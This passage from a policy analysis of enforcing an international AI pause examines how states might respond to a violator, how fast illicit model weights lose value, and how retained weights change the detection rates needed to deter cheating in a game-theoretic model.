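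A state that runs the model in its own data centres needs no outside host. Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly stricter on the other two. A ban on hosting would still stop such a state from selling the model abroad.

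Either kind of violator could respond to a ban on hosting the model by publishing the weights. It would lose its exclusive advantage, but so many people could then run the model that the ban would achieve little. The other parties have to consider this before they take away everything else the violator hoped to gain, because it would then have little to lose by publishing.

### Letting the others catch up

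Compliant parties could also train an equally capable model, which is the kind of restorative measure Iklé described. In the worked example this would hardly be necessary, since the operator exceeded the limit by only 5%. After a larger violation, the parties could allow each other one inspected training run as large as the violator's. The violator would lose its lead, but more countries would have a model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

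The other parties could instead demand a copy of the violator's weights. This would let them test what the model can do and prepare defences, and it would be much quicker than training their own model. It would not show whether the violator had deleted its weights. To check that they had the final checkpoint, the parties could compare the model's abilities with the amount of training that the usage records and electricity bills suggest.

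### How quickly the weights lose value

As long as developers elsewhere keep advancing, an illicit model soon loses its competitive value. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of AI ability. On that index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. If the violator's model matched the world's best when its chips stopped, anyone might be able to download an equally good one about four months later.

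Four months may be too short. The average gap was eight points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points takes nearly seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. Four to eight months therefore seems a reasonable range.

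Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports another Epoch finding, that the top position on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

These figures apply to an open race. Under a pause, compliant countries stop improving their models, so a violator that gets ahead keeps its lead. An eight-point lead that would last about seven months in a race could last all 36 months of the pause in Gan's example. The weights might even become more useful, since a violator whose stock of chips doubled every six months could run 16 times as many copies of the model after two years.

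The choice between a full pause and supervised progress therefore affects how much a violator can gain. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* discusses the AI Futures Project's proposal and the alternative of a complete, permanent pause. It notes that the longer a complete pause lasts, the greater the risk that someone secretly develops AI far beyond human ability. Under Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, continue developing AI openly and under inspection until 2035, then pause for five years. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's claim that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Weights stolen or trained illicitly in 2030 would probably be out of date by 2035, but weights from 2035 would keep much of their value until 2040. The drawback of supervised progress is that the permitted models themselves get closer to the dangerous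 level.

Better models elsewhere also do not make an old model less dangerous in absolute terms. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2030 can still do so in 2035, although defenders may be better prepared by then.

### Why a one-in-three chance of being caught can deter

Gan's model of a pause between two countries gives a way to estimate how much the retained weights matter for deterrence. In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects to win half of that control in an open race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The risk of catastrophe depends on how many countries are developing AI.

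| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other doesn't respond in time | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other country finds out within the response window and restarts its own programme, the race resumes and the cheating country gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when p is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

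A fairly modest chance of detection is therefore enough to deter a government that calculates like this. It protects much less against a government that goes ahead anyway, because 68% of attempts would succeed. A government might go ahead because it overestimates its chance of hiding the programme or values control more highly than Gan assumes.

More monitoring would catch more attempts, but each country will accept only a limited amount. In the model, findings arrive at random, so with a 12-month window the 32% chance of detection requires an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing and each unit of monitoring costs 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Even at that level, 51% of attempts would succeed. Reducing this to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as they would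 accept.

### When a threat to restart is credible

The threat to restart deters cheating only if the honest country would carry it out. Once it discovers the cheating, the country gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Gan's condition for a credible restart compares the country's gains from restarting with its losses. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control, worth 2, and the country has a 60% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.2. The losses are 0.6 in extra development costs and 0.2 from an extra 20% risk to its survival, or 0.8 in total. The gain is larger, so restarting is worthwhile.

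This depends heavily on how much full control is worth. If it were worth less than about 2.7 instead of 4, the honest country would do better to keep waiting, and a violator that understood this would have no reason to fear being caught.

The table's payoffs also assume milder risks than Gan's own simulation of AI development, where the risk of catastrophe is 2.3% for a full 36-month pause and 80% for a race from the start. With those figures, the leader would rather be overtaken than race, so its threat to race isn't credible at first. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement is workable only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version of the simulation, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day. But cooperation then adds so little value that, at the same monitoring cost, the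 agreement fails almost immediately.

### If the violator keeps part of its gain

Gan assumes that a timely restart returns both countries to an even race, with no advantage from the violator's secret progress, and lists this as one of the model's simplifications. A violator that keeps its weights would be better off than the model assumes.

Gan's paper does not include this extension of the example. If a violator that is caught but keeps its weights gets a payoff of V, and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of timely detection needed to deter violations is (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − V).

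| Payoff when caught (V) | Chance of detection needed | Findings needed a month | Would the parties pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0.021 | Yes |
| 1.0 (Gan's example) | 32% | 0.032 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 41% | 0.044 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 58% | 0.073 | No |
| 2.4 | 88% | 0.173 | No |
| 2.5 or more | Detection alone can't deter | – | – |

The agreement becomes too expensive to monitor when V passes about 1.76. When V is 2.5, a violator does as well by being caught as by complying, so even certain detection gives it no reason to comply. Smaller gains also shorten the life of the agreement. When V is 1.5, the parties can afford enough monitoring only while the response window is at least 9.6 months. In Gan's scenario, the window shrinks to that length in month eight or nine of the pause, whereas without retained weights the agreement lasts until month 18.9.

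V would probably depend on when the response came, since a violator caught early has less to keep. Suppose it rises in a straight line from 1.0 for a violator caught on the first day to 3.2 for one caught at the end of the 12-month window. Deterrence then requires 0.069 findings a month, again more than the parties would accept. If the other parties could take away half of what the violator would otherwise keep, for example by cutting its chips and barring the model from sale, 0.044 would be enough. The parties would accept that rate, so limits on use don't have to be perfect.

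If the parties added penalties that brought V down to zero, they could deter violations with about a third less monitoring than in Gan's example, as the first row of the table shows.

Retained weights can also weaken the threat to restart. If they give the violator an advantage in the race, the honest country will expect less than half of the strategic control. Once its expected share falls below a third, it does better by waiting than by restarting. At that point the violator's payoff from the race would be only 1.4, well below the level at which monitoring becomes too expensive. If the violator's advantage were any larger, the honest country would detect the violation and do nothing, and the violator would get the full 3.2. The higher values of V in the table therefore apply only if the violator's gain doesn't reduce the honest country's expected share, for instance because the weights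 save the violator development costs.

Responses aimed at the violator's chips, such as refusing usage licences or lowering a chip allowance, avoid part of this problem. They don't commit the honest country to a race, with its extra development costs and extra risk of catastrophe. The country may still lose trade or face retaliation, but it could have good reason to respond this way when a threat to restart development would be a bluff.
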